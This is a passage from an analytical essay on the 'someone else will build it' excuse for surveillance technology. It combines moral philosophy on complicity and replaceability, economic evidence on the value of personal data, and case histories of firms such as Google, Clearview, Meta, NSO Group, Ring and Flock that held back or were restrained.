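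The case of the two killers shows that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference to the result, but replaceability can still matter, as it does in one of Parfit's examples. A man has swallowed poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it. A builder would have a similar defence if the harm were equally certain and building the system saved someone. But a rival's business plans are rarely that certain. If there is even a slight chance that others will hold back, and nothing is lost by holding back, Parfit's later reasoning favours doing so.

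### Taking part in someone else's wrong

A surveillance vendor's customers usually do the watching, so the vendor's responsibility is often a matter of complicity. Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that one contributes to but does not carry out alone.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, John Forge considers Mikhail Kalashnikov, who invented the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect his country and in old age was distressed that people used it to kill civilians. Forge argues that anyone who knowingly equips others to do unjustified harm acts wrongly, which he calls the means principle. This is his answer to a weapons designer who may say that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. Designs also outlast the emergencies that prompted them, so people may later use a weapon designed for a good cause in the service of a bad one.

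Forge's principle applies even to people whose replacements would have provided the same means. His warning about designs also applies to software, which is even easier to copy than a rifle. But the principle is less decisive for surveillance than for weapons. Forge can assume that weapons exist to kill people and destroy things, while a licence-plate camera may help to catch a murderer but a stalker may also misuse it. The vendor and its critics would still have to argue about which harms are justified and which the vendor could foresee.

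Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that, for example, each airman who bombed Dresden in 1945 was accountable for the destruction, even though so many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference to it. In his view, each was accountable because he intentionally did his part in a joint effort. This directly answers the replacement excuse, since a person can take part in something whether or not a substitute is waiting. But participation seems too broad a test in some cases and too narrow in others. A payroll clerk at a spyware company also does a part, though a much less important one than the engineer who breaks into phones. A firm that sells storage space to anyone who pays may contribute a great deal to surveillance without joining in the customer's project.

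Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), focus on what a person knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong. They treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on factors like how bad the wrong is, how much the contributor knows and how central the contribution is. The contribution need not have been essential, as long as it could have been. A firm's complicity therefore doesn't disappear because another supplier could take its place, though the availability of that supplier may affect how serious the complicity is.

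Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be justified. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies looked after refugees in camps controlled by people responsible for the killings. Their aid helped the killers as well as the refugees, but leaving would have meant abandoning people who needed food and medicine. A careful surveillance supplier could likewise admit that it contributes to some wrongs and argue that the good it does is worth it. This defence is more honest than "someone else will" but harder to make, because the supplier has to say what the good is and show that it couldn't achieve it without contributing to the wrongs.

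### An illustration: what a month's delay is worth

Refusing to build usually changes something, although the discussion so far has mostly assumed, in the excuse's favor, that it doesn't. In a hypothetical case, a firm refuses to build a system that would track a million people. A rival will certainly build it instead, but there is a 50% chance that the refusal delays it by a month. The refusal therefore prevents an expected 500,000 person-months of tracking (0.5 × 1 month × 1,000,000 people).

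A single engineer would usually have a smaller effect than a firm, but the number of people can still make it significant:

| Chance that refusing causes a delay | Length of delay | Expected person-months without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One month | 500,000 |
| 10% | One month | 100,000 |
| 1% | One week | About 2,300 |

Parfit considers it a mistake to ignore small chances when a great many people are affected. In a close American presidential election, he reports, one vote might have about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. But the result affected some 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit could still exceed the trouble of voting. Similarly, engineers who design nuclear reactors can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe.

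Person-months measure the amount of tracking but not the harm it does. If the system mostly catches murderers, delaying it is bad. Even if the system is harmful, refusing to build it can increase the harm if the rival's version is worse. Suppose the system will run until a fixed date five years from now. If the firm builds it, it tracks a million people for 60 months. If the firm refuses, the rival tracks them for 59.5 months on average. If the rival's version does just 1% more harm to each person each month, the total harm equals that of about 60.1 months of the firm's version, slightly more than if the firm had built it. So the claim that the firm's choice makes no difference is usually false, but refusing can make things better or worse. A firm that wants to rely on the "someone else will" argument needs evidence about the rival's system as well as the rival's plans.

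### Permissible, blameworthy or useful

People who argue about the replacement excuse are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether building the system is permissible, whether the builder deserves blame, or whether refusing is the most useful thing the builder could do. An engineer who says "my quitting won't stop it" may be right that quitting isn't the most useful choice, but hasn't addressed whether building the system is permissible.

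MacAskill ranks careers by how much altruistic reason a person has to pursue them, and he leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do. His comparison of ten lives with nine therefore can't by itself show that a job is permissible.

The answers can come apart in several ways, as these cases show:

| Case | Is the act wrong? | Is the person to blame? | Would refusing be the most useful choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
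| An engineer builds a tracking tool for dissidents after the employer convincingly lies that it is for finding lost hikers | Yes, given the facts | No | Probably, if it delays the tool |
| An engineer knowingly builds a tracker for a stalker, who could easily have bought an identical one | Yes | Yes | Not if the engineer could warn the victim by playing along |
| George takes the chemical weapons job and works without zeal | Disputed | Not much | Probably not, if his replacement would do more harm |

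The deceived engineer illustrates a distinction in Parfit's draft. An act can be wrong given all the facts even if the person had good reason to think it was right, but blame should depend on what the person had reason to believe. Parfit also compares an airman who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds with a soldier who kills them with a bayonet. He thinks their acts are equally bad, but that the soldier shows a worse character and may deserve more blame. Similarly, an engineer who never meets the people a system harms may deserve less blame than an officer who uses it to stalk someone, but that doesn't make building the system permissible.

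Glover warns against a similar confusion about people who refuse, which is to assume that someone was right to give up a job on principle because we admire them for it. We can admire their honesty and courage and still think they could have done more good by staying.

Replaceability matters most to whether refusing is useful. It matters less to blame, and people sometimes think it reduces blame when hardship is what does so. We sympathise with George largely because he is ill, short of money and worried about his children, and he would deserve the same sympathy if no other chemist wanted the job.

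## How much firms gain from more personal data

If competition forces firms to collect data, a firm that collects less than its rivals should lose business. Economists have looked for such losses in web search, online retail, advertising and face recognition. Some detected no loss, while others found that firms lost more than a third of their revenue. The size of the loss depends on the firm and the kind of data it gives up.

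### Search engines that kept data for less time

In April 2008 a group of European data protection authorities asked search engines to keep records of people's searches for less time. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft's Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used these changes to test whether keeping records for less time made search results worse.

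Chiou and Tucker could not observe the quality of search results directly, so they looked at where British users went next. People who get a poor answer often search again, so worse results should send more traffic to search sites. The researchers compared the engine that had changed its policy with those that had not, over periods of two to six months, and found no detectable effect in either case.

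The test was more precise for Bing than for Yahoo. A typical search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. The two-month results for Bing rule out a rise in that share of more than about 0.03 percentage points, but those for Yahoo are compatible with a rise of about 0.22 points, a quarter of the usual level. Neither firm was the market leader. Both mainly removed details that could identify people, such as internet addresses, so the study is better evidence of the value of knowing who searched than of the value of the searches themselves.

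In April 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months, saying it had to "keep up" with its competitors. The digital rights group CDT called this a race to the bottom in *Yahoo! Data Retention*. Yahoo wanted the longer records partly to personalise news pages and shopping recommendations. Chiou and Tucker did not measure these uses, so Yahoo may have been right that it needed the records.

### Common searches and rare ones

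In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. For 5,000 searches, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied how much of its data on earlier users' clicks the algorithm could use, from all of it down to a thousandth. People then rated the results for 493 of the searches without knowing which engine had produced them.

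For popular searches, the results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and raters liked them about as much as Google's. For rare searches, the results were still improving when Cliqz used everything it had, and they were clearly worse than Google's. The rare searches, each typed about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic. The experiment can't show whether having Google's data would have let Cliqz catch up.

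Cliqz collected its click data anonymously and did not personalise the results in the experiment. Its problem was having too few users, not too little data on each one. A firm with many users may therefore be able to delete a lot of personal detail and still learn from their combined clicks. But *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023), which used data from Yahoo, found that having more data on each user helped the search engine learn more efficiently across users.

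Amazon's sales forecasts also show diminishing returns from more data. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and his co-authors found that the company's forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but that each extra period helped less. Adding data on more products did little to improve the forecasts. Forecasting toaster sales this way requires records of how many people bought each week, but not of who bought them.

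### The evidence in the Google case

In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying browser developers and phone makers to make its search engine the default. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google trains one of its ranking systems on 13 months of user data, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Google therefore gathers data about 16 times as fast as Bing.

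The court found that Google uses this data at every stage of search, from choosing which web pages to visit to ranking the results. Smaller engines have the most trouble with rare searches, recent events and local questions such as "best restaurants near me". Personal data helps with local questions because the right answer depends on where the user is. But a search engine can use someone's location to answer a question without storing that location for years.

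Other evidence in the case suggests that better methods can replace some data. Google trained a newer ranking system, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ones and got better results. It also considered using search clicks in the initial training of its Gemini AI models, but decided that the benefit did not justify it. The court saw no proof that Google's lead in search data made its AI products better than those of its rivals. This evidence concerns search data, so it leaves open how much AI developers gain from keeping people's chats.

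In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. They will get one copy of part of its web index, and they will get the search and click records behind two of its ranking systems at least twice. Google does not have to share its advertising data or the data it uses to train Gemini.

Google must first protect the privacy of the people in the records, which may remove much of what rivals need. One common method is to release a search only if enough different people have made it. This removes rare searches, which are the most likely to identify someone but also the most useful to a small engine. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters left out 99% of the different searches people had made. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, worries that the court has weakened the remedy so much that it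 may not work.

Google and the government have both appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding reversed (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), and the government wants tougher remedies (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

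### Better results and more customers

More data can improve a product without winning many customers. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied both how data improves search results and whether better results win users. For the first question, they used Bing's records for about 44,000 new search terms and measured how the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result changed as more people made the same search.

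They estimate that going from one earlier search to 5,000 raises this share by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling. By that estimate, an engine would lose about half a point if it deleted half its data on a search, and between one and a half and two points if it deleted 90%. If Bing had all of Google's data, its overall share would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment on search engine choice with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers. Only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing when asked to choose a search engine. But when offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those who accepted chose to stay with it afterwards. Many said Bing was better than they had expected. Another group took $10 to switch for just two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Almost half were still using Bing two months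 later, many because they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered to change.

The researchers made the results worse for some of those who switched to Bing by reversing their order. This cut Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points. In their simulation, giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%. If this is right, habit and unfamiliarity protect Google's market share far more than its data does, and a search engine could collect somewhat less data without losing many users.

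The court, by contrast, called scale "a cornerstone of Google's success". It relied partly on Google's own documents, which are good evidence that the company valued the data, and partly on testimony from rivals who stood to gain from receiving the data. It did not try to calculate how much of Google's success came from the data. Allcott and colleagues did, but they call that part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions and covers only new search terms. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation, so the team had ties to both sides.

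Klein and colleagues' results for rare searches fit this more easily. If each doubling of data helps about equally, a tiny search engine can double its data several times by adding fairly few searches, while Bing would need an enormous number to do the same. So new and small firms should face the most pressure to collect more data.

### How the loss changes over time

A firm that loses access to data can sometimes replace it. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment run with a Chinese company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company had been adding suggestions from China's leading search engine to its own. For 108 days, it withheld the search engine's suggestions from some of 2.3 million users, chosen at random.

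Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% by the end. Lei and colleagues think the drop shrank because the company gathered more of its own data when it stopped relying on the leader's. The effect on the main search results was smaller. They estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top result, so a 4.6% fall would reduce clicks on the top result by less than 1%.

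The leader's suggestions were not personalised, so the company lost the benefit of a rival's data rather than knowledge of its own users. But the experiment shows that a short test can make data look about twice as valuable as it is over a few months. Most firms that consider collecting less data will probably see the larger loss first.

Personal data seems to matter much more for recommending products than for answering searches. In an experiment by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, cited by Lei and colleagues, the shopping platform Alibaba recommended products to some customers without using their personal data, and engagement and purchases fell significantly. People who search tell the firm what they want, but when the firm chooses products for a shop's home page, it has to guess from what it knows about the customer.

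### Apple's limits on tracking

Advertisers often depend on data about what people do outside the app or website where an advert appears. If a shoe shop tells Meta which visitors bought something, Meta can show the shop's adverts to similar people. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to ask people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refuse, which has cut off much of this data.

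In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2024), Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues measured how much advertisers on Meta gain from data collected on their own websites and apps. The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta normally used this data to choose who saw an advert, but for a random share of people it relied on their activity on Meta's own services instead. Without the outside data, the typical cost of winning a new customer rose by about a third, and the loss hurt small advertisers more than large ones.

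A rise of that size can make advertising unprofitable. Suppose a shop makes $50 from each new customer and spends $40 on adverts to win one. If that cost rises by a third, to about $53, the shop loses about $3 on every new customer. It will then advertise less, even if its product is as good as before.

The experiment didn't change the rest of the advertising market, so it can't show what would happen if everyone lost the data at once. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), by Guy Aridor and colleagues, examines how online sellers fared after Apple's change. On Meta, people clicked more than a third less often on the kind of advert that relied on purchase data. Sellers that had depended heavily on Meta lost more than a third of their revenue compared with sellers that had not. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of Apple's change from other things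 that hurt these sellers, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping.

Most of the businesses that bore these losses did not run the tracking themselves. A small shop that advertises on Meta may never see anyone's profile, but its ads depend on Meta having those profiles. Meta therefore faces pressure from advertisers who would lose money if it stopped collecting data.

Meta itself recovered fairly quickly. In February 2022 it said that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion that year, which would have been under a tenth of its revenue. Its revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, then rose by 16% in 2023, though other causes affected both years. Meta had meanwhile invested heavily in AI to target adverts with less outside data, but small sellers had no comparable way to adapt.

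Apple's rule also disadvantaged firms that competed with its own advertising business. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the rule. The authority thought the repeated consent requests that other publishers had to show were unnecessary and especially harmful to smaller publishers, though it did not object to the aim of protecting privacy.

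### When a law binds everyone

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applied to all firms handling Europeans' data, so studies of it come closer to showing what happens when rivals have to cut back on personal data together.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The researchers estimate that this raised the cost of producing information from data by about 4% on average. So, on average, firms could give up about a quarter of their data at a fairly modest cost. However, the records covered all kinds of business data, not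 just personal data.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), studied a company that predicts what visitors to travel websites will buy. After the GDPR took effect, the company could no longer track about 12.5% of visitors. But it could track the rest for longer, partly because some of those who opted out had previously deleted their cookies and appeared as new people each time. The company's predictions did not become significantly worse, and advertisers paid more for the visitors it could still track.

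Other results were less reassuring. Samuel Goldberg, Garrett Johnson and Scott Shriver found in *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024) that recorded page views and sales from European visitors fell by about 12% at more than 1,000 websites after the GDPR took effect. Some of this was a fall in recording rather than in actual visits or sales, because websites stopped recording people who refused consent. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the same researchers, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers than to drop Google, so the market became more concentrated.

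### Why Google kept third-party cookies

A third-party cookie is a small file that lets an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. In January 2020 Google said it would remove these cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox already blocked many of them. Privacy groups had long wanted Google to do the same, but publishers and rival advertising companies objected.

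Their objection was that Google would lose much less than they would. Google can use Search, YouTube and other services where people are logged in to learn what they want. Without cookies, a newspaper that shows adverts knows little about a first-time visitor. If Google removed cookies from the most popular browser, advertisers might move their money to Google.

Using data from a trial by Google, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated in 2020 that British publishers earned about 70% less from adverts when they could not personalise them but competed with others who could. This may be the clearest measurement of what it costs a firm to hold back alone. Publishers would probably lose much less if nobody could personalise adverts, because advertisers could not switch to better-informed sellers.

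The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding promises from Google, including not to design the replacement to favour its own advertising business and not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns were resolved. Google developed replacement tools called the Privacy Sandbox and postponed the removal several times. In July 2024 it said it would let users choose instead of removing the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped plans for a separate prompt offering that choice. That October the CMA released Google from its promises, and Google retired most of the tools.

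The CMA's oversight meant that Google could not simply remove the cookies, though the CMA never ordered it to keep them. Google also faced other obstacles. It said that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers still disagreed about what to do, and many in the industry thought the replacement tools did not work well enough. Google also earned money from adverts that used cookies.

The result was bad for privacy, since Chrome users kept a form of tracking that Google had promised to end. But the competition problem was real. A small firm that collects less data mainly hurts itself, while a dominant firm that controls a browser or a phone system can stop everyone else from collecting data and keep its own. Such a firm's restraint can therefore add to its power over others, and a regulator may have good reason to slow that restraint down. A rule that also limits what the dominant firm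 does with data from its own services could address both problems.

### Police video and commercial products

A government contract can also give a firm data that it could not easily get elsewhere. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines Chinese face recognition companies that won contracts with police and other public security agencies. A company that trains its software on police video may be able to use what it learns in products for shops or banks.

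Any government contract brings a firm money and a reputation, so the researchers could not just compare firms that won contracts with firms that didn't. Instead, they compared firms hired by agencies in places with many surveillance cameras to firms hired by agencies in places with few. Both groups were paid, but the first probably got much more video. After their contracts, firms in the first group developed substantially more commercial software than the others. According to Lei and colleagues' summary of the finding, access to the government's surveillance video led to private innovation.

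Places with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as having richer customers. The researchers tried to account for this by tracking how each firm's output changed after it won a contract and by using government contracts outside public security for comparison. They measured output by counting new software, not by profit or quality. The result also depends on the firm being able to reuse the data, or software trained on it, so a contract that forbids reuse would remove much of the advantage.

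Where firms can reuse police surveillance data, a company that refuses police work loses the fee and may also face rivals with better commercial products. This competitive pressure is unusually strong, and it comes from a government's decision to share its surveillance data with its suppliers.

### Which firms are under pressure

The pressure to collect more data is strongest on firms that depend on targeted advertising or product recommendations, and on small firms that don't yet have enough data for their products to work well. It is much weaker on large firms that already have plenty. Google could probably keep its search records for a shorter time and lose few users, whereas a newspaper that stopped personalising its adverts while its competitors continued might lose most of its advertising income.

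Firms also seem to need some kinds of data much more than others. A search engine needs to know which results people clicked, but a year later it often has little need to know who those people were. An advertiser gets more from linking a purchase on one site to a person on another, a practice many people object to. A firm that says it needs "data" should therefore have to specify which data it needs and for how long.

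None of these studies covers companies that sell access to the records themselves. A search engine can learn from a click and then delete it, but police who want to know where a car was three weeks ago need the record of that car. If Flock deletes its plate records after seven days, it cannot make up the loss with a better algorithm. Diminishing returns do less to limit what such a firm loses by deleting data, and it could well lose customers to a rival that keeps records longer. But it is also harder for the firm to defend the records as a by-product of improving its service, because the service it sells is the ability to look up people's past movements.

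## Whether a rival steps in when a firm holds back

A firm that holds back loses customers only if another firm offers what it won't. People who say "if we don't, someone else will" usually assume that another firm will step in. One can check this by looking at firms that held back and asking who replaced them, how soon, on what scale and with what safeguards. The longest record of firms holding back is in face recognition.

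### Google's face search and what came after

By 2011 Google had built a tool that could photograph a room and name the people in it. Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, told an audience in Minnesota that it had a 50% chance of identifying someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online, according to the Star Tribune. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it", he told a conference that May, as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. At another event that month he called a face database "unlikely" for Google and predicted that "some company" would cross that line (Newser's *Google*). He also warned governments against badly considered laws.

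Facebook held back too. In 2017 its engineers showed colleagues a phone that was strapped to a baseball cap and spoke the names of people in the room, but the company never released it.

Schmidt's prediction came true in about five years. In 2016 a Russian firm, NtechLab, launched FindFace, which matched photos of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Clearview launched its app in 2017, according to Harvard University (2023). Around the same time, two programmers in Poland built PimEyes, a face search website that anyone can use.

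Google's restraint probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A tool that failed half the time was a poor product, and a start-up would have struggled to match even that in 2011. Face recognition became much better over the next few years, and researchers published their methods, so a handful of people could eventually build what had once needed a large company. But Google could have released its tool early and improved it as people used it. The market also lost two possible suppliers when Google and Facebook bought two of the most promising face recognition start-ups. Google bought PittPatt in 2011, and Facebook bought Face.com in 2012 and closed its service to outside developers.

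The replacements were also much smaller than a Google product would have been. Clearview stayed almost unknown until the New York Times exposed it in January 2020 (Hendrix, 2023, *Your Face Belongs to Us*). It had shared the app with investors, pitched it to businesses and offered it to thousands of police agencies, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of Kashmir Hill's book on the company. A face search built into Google's search engine could have reached hundreds of millions of people at once.

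The replacements had weak safeguards, however. Clearview copied photos from other companies' sites without asking. When Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and Google sent it legal letters, it claimed a constitutional right to use public pictures (Hill, 2021, *Your Face Is Not Your Own*). PimEyes offers a free basic search and a paid subscription. People can ask it to leave them out, NPR notes, but this protects only those who have heard of PimEyes. Google might have set stronger safeguards, though nobody knows what limits it would have chosen.

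According to an NPR broadcast carried by KUNC (2023), most people who followed Silicon Valley thought its largest firms would soon have to release face search themselves. They compared it to chatbots, which the large firms had held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT. But unlike chatbots, the face search engine PimEyes doesn't threaten Google's main business.

### Three withdrawals in one week

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies pulled back from face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its tool, Rekognition, on 10 June. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law governing it. Congress still hasn't passed one. Amazon later extended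 its pause indefinitely.

NEC, Idemia, Rank One Computing and Clearview already supplied the police and carried on, so no new company had to replace the firms that held back. In 2023 Clearview told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system.

But the withdrawals were a poor test of what happens when a major supplier holds back. Microsoft said it had no American police customers for face recognition at the time, and the best-known police user of Rekognition was a sheriff's office in Oregon. The claim that someone else would step in was therefore roughly true of these firms, partly because they gave up so little. Losing their technical safeguards may have mattered more. Microsoft had wanted independent accuracy tests for every supplier, whereas Clearview did not submit its software to the US government's standard test until 2021.

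IBM itself did not stop all work on face matching. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included face matching. IBM said the system was not general-purpose face recognition and did not break its promise.

### What a law in Illinois did to Clearview

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. EFF credits the law with effectively curbing face recognition in the state.

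A company that scanned the faces of a million Illinois residents without consent would owe $1 billion in penalties if a court counted one negligent violation per person. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. In November 2021 it shut the feature down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the law in 2020. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to its face database nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years. In a separate case, Clearview had so little cash that it gave the people suing it a claim to 23% of the company. A judge approved that deal in 2025.

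The letters from Facebook and Google had achieved much less. Clearview kept its federal customers and most of its police customers, but it lost the commercial market, which could have been far larger. The law also deters firms that nobody has sued. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, introduced a feature in late 2025 that recognises familiar visitors, but did not offer it in Illinois. A competitor could not easily take Ring's place there, because it would face the same lawsuits.

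The law is less effective against a firm that operates from abroad, as PimEyes does. It also contains exemptions, one of which is now important to Meta.

### Meta's glasses

Meta, which owns Facebook, makes glasses with a built-in camera and AI assistant. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing face recognition for them under the name "Name Tag". According to MacRumors (2026), Meta was considering having the glasses recognise people the wearer knew on a Meta service, or strangers with a public Instagram account, but they would not identify everyone.

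Meta's replies sounded much like "someone else will". It told the Times that "some products already exist in the market", and it later said that its competitors offered such a product and it did not, according to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*. There was some truth in this. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers in Boston by linking Meta's glasses to PimEyes, but they had to connect the two products themselves. Meta could make this a standard feature, and Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) ranks Meta as the leading smart glasses company by nearly any measure. If Meta holds back, no competitor can yet offer the feature to as many wearers.

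Meta had gone further than its statements suggested. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had put much of the system into an app on more than 50 million phones, without activating it. The code would have turned faces into biometric signatures, compared them with a database on the wearer's phone, and stored cropped pictures of people it failed to recognise. Meta removed nearly all of the code a day later and would not tell WIRED whether it still planned to launch the feature. It had also tested software from Rank One, one of the companies that kept supplying police after 2020 (WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*).

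Meta has a better argument for facial recognition than the existence of competitors. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in July that blind users most often ask the company to tell them who is in the room. He added that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering who they are talking to (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Both groups want to recognise people they already know, he said, which doesn't require a central database of faces. Those needs would justify a much narrower product than one that names strangers with public Instagram accounts.

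Three US senators questioned the plan in March, and EPIC (2026) and 63 other groups opposed it in a joint letter. Texas opened an investigation into the glasses in May. In September, families from Illinois and California filed a proposed class action claiming that Meta had used photos of users and non-users to develop the system (Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026)). In what appears to be the same case, Meta argued that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their photos. It also argued that the Illinois law, which exempts certain financial institutions, does not apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary (Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*). If the court accepts this argument, other large technology companies with payment businesses may try it too.

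By mid-September 2026 Meta had not released the feature, though it may yet do so. A month earlier, the patent office had published Meta's application for glasses that identify people and make highlight videos of an evening. But fifteen years after Schmidt's prediction, no large company had made naming strangers an ordinary consumer feature, though the technology had long been good enough.

### Spyware after the blacklisting of NSO Group

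In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling them technology without a licence. NSO didn't choose to hold back, but its blacklisting shows what happens when a leading supplier gets into trouble.

NSO's customers already had alternatives when the United States blacklisted the company. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that NSO's Pegasus and a second spyware program, Cytrox's Predator, were running at the same time in June 2021 on the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician. Different governments seemed to be operating them. Cytrox's parent group, Intellexa, kept selling Predator after NSO's blacklisting. The United States blacklisted Intellexa too in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in March 2024. Predator's known servers became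 mostly inactive, but by that September the security company Recorded Future was reporting new ones.

The best count of the market is the Atlantic Council think tank's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*, in which Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) identified 435 companies, investors and individuals connected to spyware in 42 countries, including 49 vendors. The following year's edition raised the total to 561 in 46 countries. Known investors increased from 94 to 128, and those based in the United States from 11 to 31, while the US government was trying to restrict the industry.

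These figures make it hard to argue that blacklisting NSO left governments with nowhere to buy spyware, but they don't show that the industry grew by the same proportions. The researchers can count only what they find, and some newly found entries may already have been in the market. Some of the American investors were hedge funds and trading firms with shares in Cognyte, a listed company that also sells other surveillance products. The number of firms is also a poor measure of how many phones they hack.

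Paragon, another Israeli firm, is an example of a more careful replacement. It said it sold only to democratic governments. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 people, including journalists and activists. Paragon stopped working with Italy, where some of those people lived. It was probably a better supplier than NSO in that it dropped a customer fairly quickly, but choosing democracies as customers had not prevented the abuse. ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration paused it, and ICE revived it in 2025.

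The restrictions did hurt NSO. It laid off staff and struggled with its debts, and in 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its technology after the White House objected. Israel also cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, and QuaDream, a smaller Israeli vendor, reportedly closed in 2023. But American investors bought NSO in 2025, and the restrictions evidently didn't stop the trade. They may have prevented a good deal of spying, but nobody knows how many people governments would have hacked without them.

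Spyware is unusually easy to replace. A few dozen specialists can build it, its customers are governments that pay well and keep the purchase secret, and a vendor can move to another country or start again under another name. A customer boycott has little effect on such a firm, so we can't infer much from NSO's rivals about what would happen if a consumer company held back.

### Ring, Flock and Axon

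Ring sells doorbell cameras to homeowners. For years it let police use its neighbourhood app to ask residents for video, but it ended this in January 2024 after long criticism. The following year, after its founder returned to run it, Ring itself, rather than a rival, brought the requests back through Axon, which makes body cameras and evidence software for police.

In October 2025 Ring announced a similar arrangement with Flock. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advert for a feature that uses neighbours' cameras to find lost dogs, and many viewers thought the same system could look for people. Within days, before any Ring video had gone to Flock, the two companies cancelled their plan. Ring said the work would have taken much more time and money than it expected, and did not mention the criticism.

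The cancellation changed less than it seemed to because Ring kept its arrangement with Axon, though that arrangement covered fewer agencies. Police departments that used Axon's software could still ask Ring owners for footage, and owners could refuse. Departments that used only Flock lost a convenient way to ask, and Flock's search tools did not gain access to footage from people's front doors.

Axon also competes directly with Flock. The two companies were partners until they fell out in early 2025, and that April Axon announced its own fixed licence-plate camera. A city that cancels its Flock contract can therefore buy similar cameras fairly quickly, as some have done. Other cities have stopped using licence-plate readers. Austin, Texas, let its programme end in June 2025 after residents and council members objected.

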